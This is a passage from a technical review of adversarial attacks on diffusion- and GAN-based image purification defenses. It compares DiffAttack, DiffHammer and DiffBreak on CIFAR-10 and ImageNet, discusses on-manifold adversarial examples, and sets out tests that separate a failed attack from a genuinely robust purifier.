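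| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst-of-ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

DiffHammer was also fast. Wang and colleagues counted how many iterations each attack needed to achieve 90% of the best attack's effect, within a limit of 150. DiffHammer needed 13 to 20 in these tests. PGD needed 112 for DiffPure's worst-of-ten score and did not reach 90% within the limit on the other three measures. Wang and colleagues give DiffHammer's overall range as 10 to 30 iterations, but it needed 38 to 46 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This measure somewhat favours DiffHammer, because DiffHammer was itself the best attack in every CIFAR-10 comparison.

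As evidence for the dilemma, Wang and colleagues note that up to 46% of attacked images were misclassified after some of the ten purifications and classified correctly after others. Mixed results alone do not show that the paths need different perturbations, because a single perturbation could push every path towards the same wrong class but leave many of them near the boundary, where the purifier's noise determines the label. Stronger evidence is that ordinary averaging often lost one iteration's successes at the next, while DiffHammer retained more of them.

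DiffHammer's advantage over PGD disappeared with adversarially trained classifiers. One such classifier, placed behind DiffPure, averaged 53.3% under PGD and 53.7% under DiffHammer. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the gradients of different paths conflict less.

All these comparisons used the faulty gradient code described earlier, which weakened plain PGD as well as DiffHammer. The table alone therefore cannot show whether averaging was the problem.

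### DiffBreak's theorem and the chain rule

Kassis and colleagues reject the premises of both attacks. They argue that the ordinary classification loss, when differentiated correctly, already steers the denoising network, so special losses and path selection are unnecessary. They support this with Theorem 3.1 of *DiffBreak*, which describes the attack as optimizing the entire denoising process by "modifying the parameters" of the score network at each step until the purifier produces adversarial outputs.

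The attacker can change the network's input but not its weights. In the theorem's notation, the weights depend on the attacked image x, but this only restates that the network's output depends on its input.

The substance of the proof is an identity between two ways of writing one gradient. Let Q(x) be the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's noise n. In terms of the purified image z, the proof amounts to

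∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | z) · ∇ₓ p(z | x) dz = E[ ∇ₓ P(wrong | g(x, n)) ]

In the first form, the classifier's output for each possible purified image is fixed, and the attacker changes only how likely each image is. Kassis and colleagues conclude from this that the attack targets the score network rather than the classifier. The second form, which an attack computes in practice, applies the chain rule through the classifier and then back through every denoising step. Since the two forms are equal, the identity cannot establish which network causes a misclassification.

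The identity also holds for any sufficiently smooth random preprocessing. For example, a purifier that returned the same grey square for every input would satisfy it with a gradient of zero, and no attack could change its output. The theorem therefore does not prove that DiffPure is vulnerable, or set a lower bound on the size of the gradient or the success rate of an attack.

The exact gradient of the expected classification loss already includes the input's effect on every denoising step, so an attacker does not need DiffAttack's second loss to influence the denoising path. The extra loss might still help the search avoid a poor local maximum, as intermediate losses sometimes do in training deep networks, but this has to be tested by experiment.

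The theorem also concerns an average over all possible noise, but an attacker has only a limited number of runs. It does not rule out cases like the two-cluster example above, where an attacker with ten samples would usually learn almost nothing about the average.

### The three attacks with corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues reran the attacks with their own gradient code, using the same 256 CIFAR-10 images, classifier and scoring rules as in their tests of the plain attack.

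| Attack | DiffPure, worst-of-ten | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst-of-ten | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Classification loss only | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The majority-vote results for DiffPure are almost identical. DiffAttack matched the plain attack, and DiffHammer fooled the system on three more images. On GDMP, DiffAttack fooled the system on six more images than the plain attack, which is too few to mean much. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, DiffAttack did worse than the plain attack, leaving DiffPure with 42.21% robust accuracy compared with 32.81%. The deviated-reconstruction loss thus has no consistent benefit once the gradients are computed correctly.

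The results for DiffHammer are less clear than Kassis and colleagues suggest. On GDMP, DiffHammer left 22 more images correctly classified under the majority vote than the plain attack did, which they take as confirmation of their theory. On DiffPure, it left 18 fewer under worst-of-ten scoring, which they attribute to random variation. If the results are treated as independent samples, the two gaps are 2.4 and 2.3 standard errors, so the evidence for both is about equally strong.

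DiffHammer's design offers a possible explanation for both. It targets the largest group of paths that share a weakness, even if that group is a minority. A perturbation that fools 30% of paths has a 97% chance of causing at least one error in ten purifications, but it will usually fail against a majority vote. Selecting paths may therefore help an attacker who can resubmit an image but hinder one who must fool a majority of purifications. Confirming this would take a larger test.

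The corrected code also changed DiffHammer's lead over the plain attack. Under worst-of-ten scoring on GDMP, DiffHammer led by nine points in the original study but trailed by one with the corrected code. On DiffPure, its lead only shrank from about eight points to seven. The two studies used different attack settings, but faulty gradients explain the original advantage on GDMP better than they explain the one on DiffPure.

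### Whether gradients through DiffPure vanish

In the corrected comparison on DiffPure, using a loss with shorter paths to the input, rather than one whose gradient must pass through every step, made no difference to the majority-vote result. This suggests that vanishing or exploding gradients are not the main obstacle, contrary to the assumption behind DiffAttack. If they were, the shorter paths should have made the attack clearly stronger.

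The comparison with BPDA supports the same conclusion. BPDA, which ignores the purifier's Jacobian, left DiffPure with 72% accuracy under the majority vote. Including the Jacobian lowered this to 39%. A Jacobian that had shrunk to numerical zero or become random could not have made the attack so much stronger.

The small rounding error that Kassis and colleagues found in DiffPure's gradient can also be used to roughly estimate the gradient's size. The error was about 0.0001 in absolute terms and 0.00007 times the gradient's length, so the gradient's length was about 1.4 after 100 denoising steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a PGD step of 2/255 would change the loss by at most about 0.6, to a first-order approximation. That change is neither negligible nor implausibly large, but the estimate comes from a single image.

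This evidence contradicts only the claim that a chain of about a hundred steps makes the gradient through DiffPure too small or too large to use. It does not show that every such gradient is informative. Gradients from different runs still disagree, and some images may survive the attack because the averaged gradient is poor.

By contrast, MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier, did owe its high score to missing gradients, though they had not vanished along the chain. Like some purifiers mentioned earlier, it uses the input only as guidance, and the original attack left out the guidance gradients. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. When Kassis and colleagues included those gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

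### A low-frequency attack

About four in ten images still withstood the ℓ∞ attacks under DiffPure's majority vote. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the purifier's randomness. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and the purifier's noise easily hides these fine patterns. They therefore designed an attack that changes larger areas smoothly. This fits the Gaussian example, in which the purifier removes fine variations but lets broad ones through.

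The attack combines direct changes to the pixels with a series of smoothing filters. These filters have separate settings for each pixel, unlike an ordinary blur, which treats every part of an image alike. The attack learns the settings through the same exact gradients, so it can concentrate its changes where they mislead the classifier most and are least visible. The filtering method comes from earlier work by two of the same researchers on removing watermarks from images.

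The attack must keep a perceptual distance called LPIPS below 0.05, instead of staying within an ℓ∞ budget. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, and is meant to reflect how different the images look to people. The attack reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 0% on ImageNet with all three classifiers tested, and to about 3% on CIFAR-10. GDMP kept at most 0.4% accuracy on either dataset. Adversarial training did not help, as DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

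These figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because the LPIPS limit allows a colour value to change by more than 8/255. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier and a vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 47.72% under the ℓ∞ attack and 3.13% under the low-frequency attack. Part of this difference may come from the size of the changes rather than their smoothness. Running the low-frequency attack within the 8/255 limit would show how much smoothness contributes.

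The result also depends on whether people would overlook the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier studies and say it guarantees that the changes are imperceptible. That claim is too strong for a limit on an automatic measure, although readers can judge the example images for themselves. Kassis and colleagues also tried an older attack that slightly warps the image. It too defeated every system under the majority vote, but it visibly distorted the ImageNet pictures.

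## Adversarial examples that the generative model can itself produce

The low-frequency attack relies on changes that survive purification. In the extreme case, the attacker submits an image that the generative model can itself produce, so a perfect purifier would leave it unchanged. If the classifier mislabels that image, it is an on-manifold adversarial example. Whether such images exist does not depend on gradients, so they could defeat even a purifier whose gradients really had vanished.

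### What "the manifold" refers to

A manifold is a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. If a program draws the letter A at varying positions, sizes and angles, for example, a handful of numbers describes every picture, although each picture may have 784 pixels. Research on purification uses the word for three different sets of images:

- The true manifold contains the images that the real source of the data can produce. Nobody knows it exactly for photographs.
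- The generator's range contains every image G(z) that a particular generator can produce.
- The high-density region contains the images to which a trained model gives a probability above some threshold.

Defense-GAN searches the generator's range, while PixelDefend and diffusion purifiers move images towards a high-density region. An attack depends on the set that the purifier uses, even where that set differs from the true manifold.

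Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define on-manifold adversarial examples by the true distribution p. The classifier must give the altered image x̃ a label other than the original label y, while y must remain the most probable label under p, meaning p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′. The second condition excludes an image that has changed from a 5 into a 6.

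A generator's range usually differs from the true manifold. A continuous generator turns neighbouring codes into similar images, so between a code for a 3 and a code for a 7 it must produce shapes that are neither. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a version of this for high-density regions. If the classes form more separate clusters than the distribution of codes does, the generator gives substantial probability to some images that almost never occur in the real data.

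Jang and colleagues then moved points off simple two-dimensional curves by a distance of 0.2 and projected them back with a trained generator. The projected points were on average between 0.65 and 1.52 from the originals, farther than the attack had moved them. Some of the projection searches began near the wrong class and stayed there, and others ended between classes. Giving the generator a separate cluster of codes for each class cut the error to about 30% of its previous value.

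Diffusion models have similar mismatches. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) trained a score network on points from an ellipse, and long Langevin runs with that network produced a distribution substantially different from the data. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), samples stayed close to the training points when the score was slightly smoothed and spread along the rest of the manifold when it was smoothed more. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion purifiers push unfamiliar images towards training images, which can make a classifier mislabel images it would otherwise get right.

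### The limit on a perfect projection

Let M be the set that a purifier projects onto, and let π(x) be the point of M closest to x. If x′ is already in M, its closest point is x′ itself, so

f(π(x′)) = f(x′)

If x′ is also within the budget ε of a real image x and the classifier mislabels x′, the attack succeeds. The robust accuracy of a perfect projection therefore cannot exceed the share of images for which the classifier correctly labels every point of M within ε of the image.

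Suppose x lies at most η from M, and the attacker moves it by at most ε in Euclidean distance. The attacked image is then at most η + ε from M, so its projection is at most η + 2ε from x. A perfect projection is therefore safe if the classifier is right at every point of M within η + 2ε of x.

Without a purifier, the classifier has to be right at every point within ε of the input. Projection removes most of the directions an attacker can use but more than doubles the distance over which the classifier must be reliable. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack confined to a generator's range can explore at most as many dimensions as the latent code has.

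The limit also applies to an idealized diffusion model. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, for data on a smooth manifold, one ideal denoising step x + σ²s(x, σ) approaches the closest-point projection as the noise level σ goes to zero. DiffPure uses much more noise, so it also changes images that are already on the manifold.

### Attacking Defense-GAN through its latent codes

The attack that unrolled Defense-GAN's projection loop succeeded on at most 30% of images. On MNIST alone, Samangouei and colleagues measured 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy for four classifiers under that attack, which took only 100 steps.

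Samangouei and colleagues also reported that a longer projection loop made the defense more robust to gradient attacks. Under FGSM, one classifier kept 94.7% accuracy with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But accuracy also rose over that range on adversarial images crafted on another network, without gradients through the loop. The improvement may therefore have come largely from better reconstructions.

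Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching over a different variable, a method they call reparameterization. It needs a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), without differentiating through g.

For a perfect version of Defense-GAN, the generator G is such a function. Starting from the code whose image was closest to x, Athalye and colleagues minimized

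‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original. The second is low when the classifier mislabels that image, and c sets its weight. The gradient is

J_Gᵀ [ 2(G(z) − x) + c∇ℓ(G(z)) ]

where J_G is the generator's Jacobian. It appears once, whereas the unrolled gradient contains a product over up to 200 search steps. The generator that Samangouei and colleagues describe has only four layers with trained weights, so the gradient has little opportunity to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per image in under a minute.

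The search found an adversarial example for every image, but it had no distance limit, so the distance it needed is more informative than its success rate. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of 1.45 in Euclidean length, while the latent search needed 1.46 times as much, or about 2.1. Part of that increase probably arose because the generator could not reproduce the original images exactly. A perfect projection would therefore have made these digits only moderately harder to attack.

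But these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is inexact, so it usually returns a slightly different image from the one submitted, even when the generator can produce the submitted image exactly. That small change was enough to restore the correct label.

Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real defense with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%. They allowed a Euclidean change of up to about 4.0, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. They concluded that the principle behind Defense-GAN gives 0% robust accuracy and that imperfections in the projection were stopping the theoretically best attack.

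### Imperfect projection as an obstacle to search

An inaccurate projection is a real defense if no permitted image can fool it reliably. If such images exist but are hard to find, the inaccuracy only hinders the attacker's search. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, tested this in a 2019 revision of their paper. They kept the latent search but added random noise of length σ to each generated image, and averaged the attack's loss over 100 noise samples per step:

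maximize E[ L(f(G(z) + σu), y) ], with ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

Here u is a random vector of length 1, and L is high when the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one. The attacker now looks for an image whose neighbours the classifier also tends to mislabel. If the projection returns a neighbour instead of the submitted image, the attack can still succeed.

With σ = 0.5, this attack reduced the real Defense-GAN to 3% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Jalal and colleagues used the same budget and projection settings as Athalye and colleagues, with 20,000 search steps and 20 starts. Adversarial examples therefore existed within this budget for nearly all the digits that BPDA had failed to make it misclassify, and the inaccurate projection had mainly made them hard to find.

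Jalal and colleagues also attacked the projection with the settings its designers recommended, 200 steps and ten starts. The projection's output varies more between runs with these settings, so they tried six values of σ, from 1 to 3.5, on each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. This figure is less certain because Defense-GAN is random, and six attempts per image give an attacker more chances to succeed by chance. Both figures also come from attacks that allowed changes nearly three times as large as the average change that fooled the undefended classifier, so Defense-GAN may protect better against smaller changes.

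The result does not necessarily hold for diffusion purifiers, which add much more randomness. An isolated misclassified image is unlikely to remain misclassified after DiffPure, since the noise will usually turn it into a different image. For some originals, there may be no permitted change that reliably fools the purifier.

### Errors on a manifold known exactly

With photographs, a supposed on-manifold example may only reflect a mistake in the generator. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Spheres* by defining the data themselves. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to identify which sphere the point was on.

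A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD attacks that started from random points, and rescaled the result after each step to keep it on its original sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Perfect purification here would rescale an input to the nearer sphere, which would leave all these errors unchanged. An easier attack on the purified system would be to move an input from the inner sphere past the halfway point between the spheres, only 0.15 away, so that the projection chooses the wrong sphere. The experiment shows that a classifier can have errors on the manifold that random testing misses, even when an off-manifold attack needs a smaller change.

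Gilmer and colleagues also proved that rare errors can still be close to most points. For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. On a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to any given equator, so even a very small region of errors is near many of them.

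This relationship fits real images less closely. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set containing 1% of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors to be moved further away without reducing their number.

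### Are these just ordinary errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors, so training better classifiers should reduce them. If that is right, such examples reveal a weakness in today's classifiers rather than in the idea of purification.

To test their claim, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts with known transformations, so they knew the true manifold. They also used images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and approximated those manifolds with a separate generator for each class. Their on-manifold attack searched near an image's latent code for another code whose generated image the classifier would mislabel.

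Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it, and projecting the attacked letters back onto it nearly always recovered the original. This supports the first premise of purification for attacks that ignore the purifier. On-manifold adversarial examples were harder to find but existed in every dataset. Networks trained on more images made fewer test errors and were harder to fool with on-manifold examples, while their vulnerability to ordinary attacks hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold robustness was weaker for clothing images, where the generators were less accurate.

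*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this study and related ones used synthetic data or small datasets. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, extended the comparison to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked networks that had been trained normally, on pixel attacks, or on attacks that changed a generator's latent code.

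| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel PGD | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
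| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

The three MNIST networks have almost the same clean accuracy, yet their accuracy under latent attacks ranges from 11% to 97%. Test error therefore doesn't determine on-manifold robustness across training methods. This is compatible with the results of Stutz and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the amount of data. Training against latent attacks helped on the larger datasets too, but most attacks still succeeded.

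The latent attacks limited how much the latent code could change but not how much the image could, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images can be far from the originals. They used class-conditional generators to preserve the label. If some images still stopped resembling their class, the figures overstate the classifiers' errors. The figures also provide little evidence of how robust the classifiers are within the usual limits on pixel changes.

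A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, did limit the size of the change, to 0.5 in ℓ2. It approximated the manifold by the directions in which training images of a class vary most. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when attacks could use only the 500 directions of greatest variation, out of 3,072, and 22% when they could use only the 500 of least variation. The experiment did not include a purifier, but in the Gaussian example above, purification best preserves changes along directions of high variation.

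Better classifiers can thus reduce on-manifold errors, but high test accuracy doesn't guarantee that they have. Results on the spheres problem support the same conclusion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for this problem, and Gilmer and colleagues trained a specially designed network that solved it perfectly with unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, the same network still had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

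The objection also implies the main point about purification, that even a perfect projection leaves errors on the manifold in place. Only changes to the classifier can remove them.

Jalal and colleagues accept this in their defense, which uses the generator to train the classifier. They search for pairs of codes that produce similar images that the classifier labels differently, and train it to treat each pair alike. Adding this to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on MNIST from 89.9% to 96.3% under a 40-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. With a budget of 2.5, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 76.1% for adversarial training alone. They tested only PGD with up to 100 steps, so it is unclear how far the small drop between budgets reflects robustness rather than a weak attack.

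On a face dataset, an ordinary classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of the valid pairs. None of those images changed the final label after purification, which Jalal and colleagues again attribute to imperfect projection. After retraining, the share of pairs with different labels fell to 22%.

### Searching with diffusion models

Recent attacks apply the same idea to diffusion models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a method by Chen and colleagues called DiffAttack, which is unrelated to the attack on purifiers of the same name discussed above. It uses a deterministic diffusion process to convert a photograph into a latent code, then changes the code by backpropagating a classifier's loss through the denoising steps. Unlike the search through Defense-GAN's generator, this attack has to differentiate through a chain of steps, so reparameterization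 alone does not remove the problem of long gradient paths.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids the chain of denoising steps by changing an image's latent code in the autoencoder that many diffusion models use to compress images. The gradient is easier to compute because the search uses only the autoencoder, but the diffusion model may not give the resulting image high probability.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes another attack, Diff-PGD, which applies a diffusion-based purification step while optimizing the image. This favours changes that remain after purification, which an attack on a purifier also needs.

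Realistic inputs also cause errors outside image classification. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) starts from the latent codes of real driving scenes and searches nearby for scenes that cause errors in a road-mapping system. The search keeps the road layout fixed and favours plausible changes such as shadows and different road textures. A purifier trained on driving scenes would probably not remove an ordinary shadow.

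Most of these attacks allow changes beyond the usual pixel budgets, so their success rates are not comparable to DiffPure's robust accuracy. *SCOOTER* (2025) uses human judges to test whether images from three diffusion-based attacks look real. The closest evidence under a standard budget is still the attack by Uesato and colleagues, described earlier, which found misclassified images to which a PixelCNN assigned high probability. A similar search with a diffusion model, tested on DiffPure over many random purifications, would show how often such images stay misclassified after DiffPure adds noise and removes it.

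## Tests that tell a failed attack from a robust purifier

An attacker may find no such images because the search was poor, so evaluators also need to test the attack.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defense is obstructing gradients. If the purifier is randomized, chance can produce some of these results and hide others.

An iterative attack such as PGD should do at least as well as the single-step FGSM. If it does worse, it is probably stuck. When the gradient through a long purification chain changes direction within a fraction of a PGD step, PGD's small steps can partly cancel out, while FGSM still moves each pixel by the full budget. The purifier's randomness can hide this problem. If an evaluator scores the image after each of 100 PGD steps, PGD gets 100 chances of a lucky draw and FGSM gets one. For a fair comparison, the evaluator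 should score one final image from each attack and run the purifier the same number of times on both.

A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the defense, should be at least as strong as an attack that uses none. Thermometer encoding is a defense that turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros. When its designers tested an adversarially trained version, their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but images made to fool another network left only 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA. If the purifier is random, the white-box attack may be weaker only because it averages over too few random draws, and averaging over more should then make it the stronger attack. Even when the white-box attack is stronger, that is only weak evidence that it works properly, because purifiers remove most perturbations made for the classifier alone, which makes those attacks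 easy to beat.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time. A limit of 128/255 is already enough for the attacker to turn every image the same shade of grey. The output then no longer depends on the original image, so with ten equally common classes, average accuracy cannot exceed 10%, whatever noise the purifier draws. If accuracy stays clearly above 10% under an attack with this limit, the attack has failed.

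If random sampling of 100,000 or more permitted images finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the attack may have failed. But a random purifier easily produces this result by chance, because an image that is misclassified after 0.01% of purifications will almost certainly be misclassified at least once in 100,000. Evaluators therefore need to purify each apparent adversarial example again and count it only if it is still misclassified repeatedly. At the speed that Kassis and colleagues measured for batches of 128 draws, 100,000 purifications would take almost six hours per CIFAR-10 image.

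Finally, an attack should succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Measured accuracy can rise slightly by chance, but if it stays flat over a wide range of budgets, the attack may be failing. Falling accuracy is limited evidence that the attack works, because large changes can ruin an image whatever their direction. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size helps to show how much of the fall comes from the direction the attack chose.

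### Checking the gradient against the purifier

A finite-difference test checks whether the computed gradient describes the real purifier. The evaluator fixes the purifier's noise n, chooses a direction u of length 1 and a small distance h, and compares

[ L(x + hu, n) − L(x − hu, n) ] / (2h)  with  ∇ₓL(x, n) · u

The left side uses only forward runs, so mistakes in the backward code cannot affect it. Both runs must use the same noise, or the difference between draws will be much larger than the effect of a small h.

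Testing along the computed gradient gives a large signal, but the test still passes if the code omits a part of the gradient at right angles to the rest. Random directions expose the omission, though in 3,072 dimensions each picks up only about 1/55 of the gradient's length, so the arithmetic must be precise.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* compared checkpointed gradients with ordinary backpropagation. This comparison misses any error that the two share, but a finite difference can catch it. In Hill and colleagues' original energy-based purifier, for example, automatic differentiation leaves out the curvature at the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, but a finite difference that spans a boundary includes it.

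Repeating the test with a step as large as the attack's, and then with fresh noise, helps to locate a problem.

| Tiny step, fixed noise | Step of 2/255, fixed noise | Step of 2/255, average over fresh noise | Likely reason for a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient is wrong | Not needed | Not needed | Faulty code, or derivatives that the software misses |
| Gradient is right | Loss does not rise as predicted | Not needed | The slope changes too quickly, or the function is a staircase |
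| Gradient is right | Loss rises | Loss does not rise | Too little averaging, or no change that works for most draws |
| Gradient is right | Loss rises | Loss rises | Poor step sizes, too few steps, or real robustness |

An evaluator can also fix the noise for a whole attack. Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defenses because they are easier to evaluate, and argue that a truly robust defense loses nothing by becoming deterministic. Liu and colleagues showed that diffusion purifiers do lose robustness when the attacker knows the noise. So if knowing the noise hardly helps an attack, the attack is probably failing because of its gradient.

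### Running the attack longer and scoring it again

Evaluators should continue an attack until accuracy stops falling. *AMRM-Pure* uses 200 PGD steps with 20 samples per gradient, the settings at which Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure stopped improving. A different purifier may need more steps or samples. Accuracy can also stop falling because the attack is stuck, so evaluators should restart it from another point or try another method.

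Attack software may return the wrong image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the PGD implementations in four widely used code libraries return the last image they tried, even if an earlier image fooled the classifier and the last one does not. With a random purifier, returning the first misclassified image is no safer, so the evaluator can save several candidates, use one set of random draws to choose among them, and score the chosen image on fresh draws.

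Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule when attacking a defense that randomly switches off parts of a network. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. Accuracy still fell below 10%, so lucky draws could not explain the result.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test, which checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples planted by the evaluator. They keep the defended network except its last layer. For each clean image, they collect random points well inside the perturbation budget and others at its edge, then train a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should succeed on nearly every image,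 and they set the pass mark at 95%. To check that the test is not too easy, they also try random sampling with about as many attempts as the attack makes.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. In one, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images, because some layers kept updating their statistics during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

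The test would need changes for diffusion purifiers. Purification mostly removes the fine, unrelated changes that distinguish random edge points from the clean image, so the new last layer might be unable to separate the two groups. An evaluator could plant a change that survives purification, such as a slight overall brightening, but an attack might find that change more easily than a real adversarial example.

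### Compression-based purifiers

In August 2025, *Keep It Real* reported attacks on purifiers that compress and then decompress each image. Some of the attacks used BPDA with a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the purifier. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with a budget of 8/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural compression models, and the version of CRDR in the table fills in realistic detail.

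| Purifier | No attack | Attack on classifier alone | Real gradient | BPDA with identity | BPDA with U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| CRDR | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior clearly shows two of the warning signs. Attacking the classifier alone worked far better than using the purifier's real gradient. Also, with 400 steps, raising the attack budget from 2/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 79.1% to 77.8%. The U-Net attack confirmed that the purifier offered almost no protection.

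CRDR shows why convergence matters. The real-gradient attack in the table took ten steps. On a subset of 5,000 images, accuracy was 24.4% after ten steps, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400, when it was still falling slightly. The study compares CRDR's accuracy of 35.9% after ten steps at 4/255 with 38.7% for DiffPure and describes their robustness as comparable, but CRDR's accuracy was 19.2% after 400 steps.

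The researchers attribute CRDR's remaining robustness to realistic detail rather than gradient masking. A low-realism version kept only 7.7% accuracy under a 400-step attack at 4/255, though its loss surface was about as rough as the realistic version's. This supports a role for realism but doesn't rule out masking in both versions. When they applied CRDR several times in a row, attacks through fewer rounds worked better than attacks through all of them, which they acknowledge is a sign of some masking.

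Repeated JPEG compression gives the clearest example of a short-chain test, in which the attack uses gradients through fewer rounds than the defense runs. The defense compressed each image 50 times. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 67.9% under an attack through all 50 rounds, 58.8% through ten, and 7.1% through one. If the attack through a shorter chain works better, the full gradient was a poor guide. If it works worse, the shorter chain may approximate the defense poorly. That risk is greater with diffusion purifiers than with JPEG, because later rounds of JPEG compression change the image little.

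### A stand-in that failed against a diffusion purifier

The same researchers attacked Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier, using a U-Net as a stand-in for the purifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet images was 69% under attack and 68% without it. Like the unchanged images in PixelDefend's own test, this result shows only that the attack failed. The researchers suspected that the U-Net had not captured the large variation in the purifier's outputs.

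They also tried a budget of 64/255. The U-Net attack lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 12.0%, while random noise lowered it from 61.3% to 27.0%. They considered the two results comparable and concluded that the gradients carried no usable signal. The 15-point gap in final accuracy suggests that the gradients carried some signal at this larger budget.

Next, they attacked a weaker version of the purifier with nine denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. They started with 64 correctly classified images, ran 100 PGD steps at 8/255, and scored the system after each PGD step. Nine images, or 14.1%, were classified correctly every time. Average accuracy between steps 50 and 100 was 28.1%, and the lowest was 21.9%.

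The 14.1% is not comparable with the 69% from the U-Net attack, because it excludes images that the system got wrong at the start, and a single failure in 100 steps is enough for an image to count as lost. Counting the excluded images as errors lowers the 28.1% average to 19.9%, which is fairer to compare with the 69%. The gap is still far too large for chance, but some of it may come from the weaker purifier rather than the better gradients.

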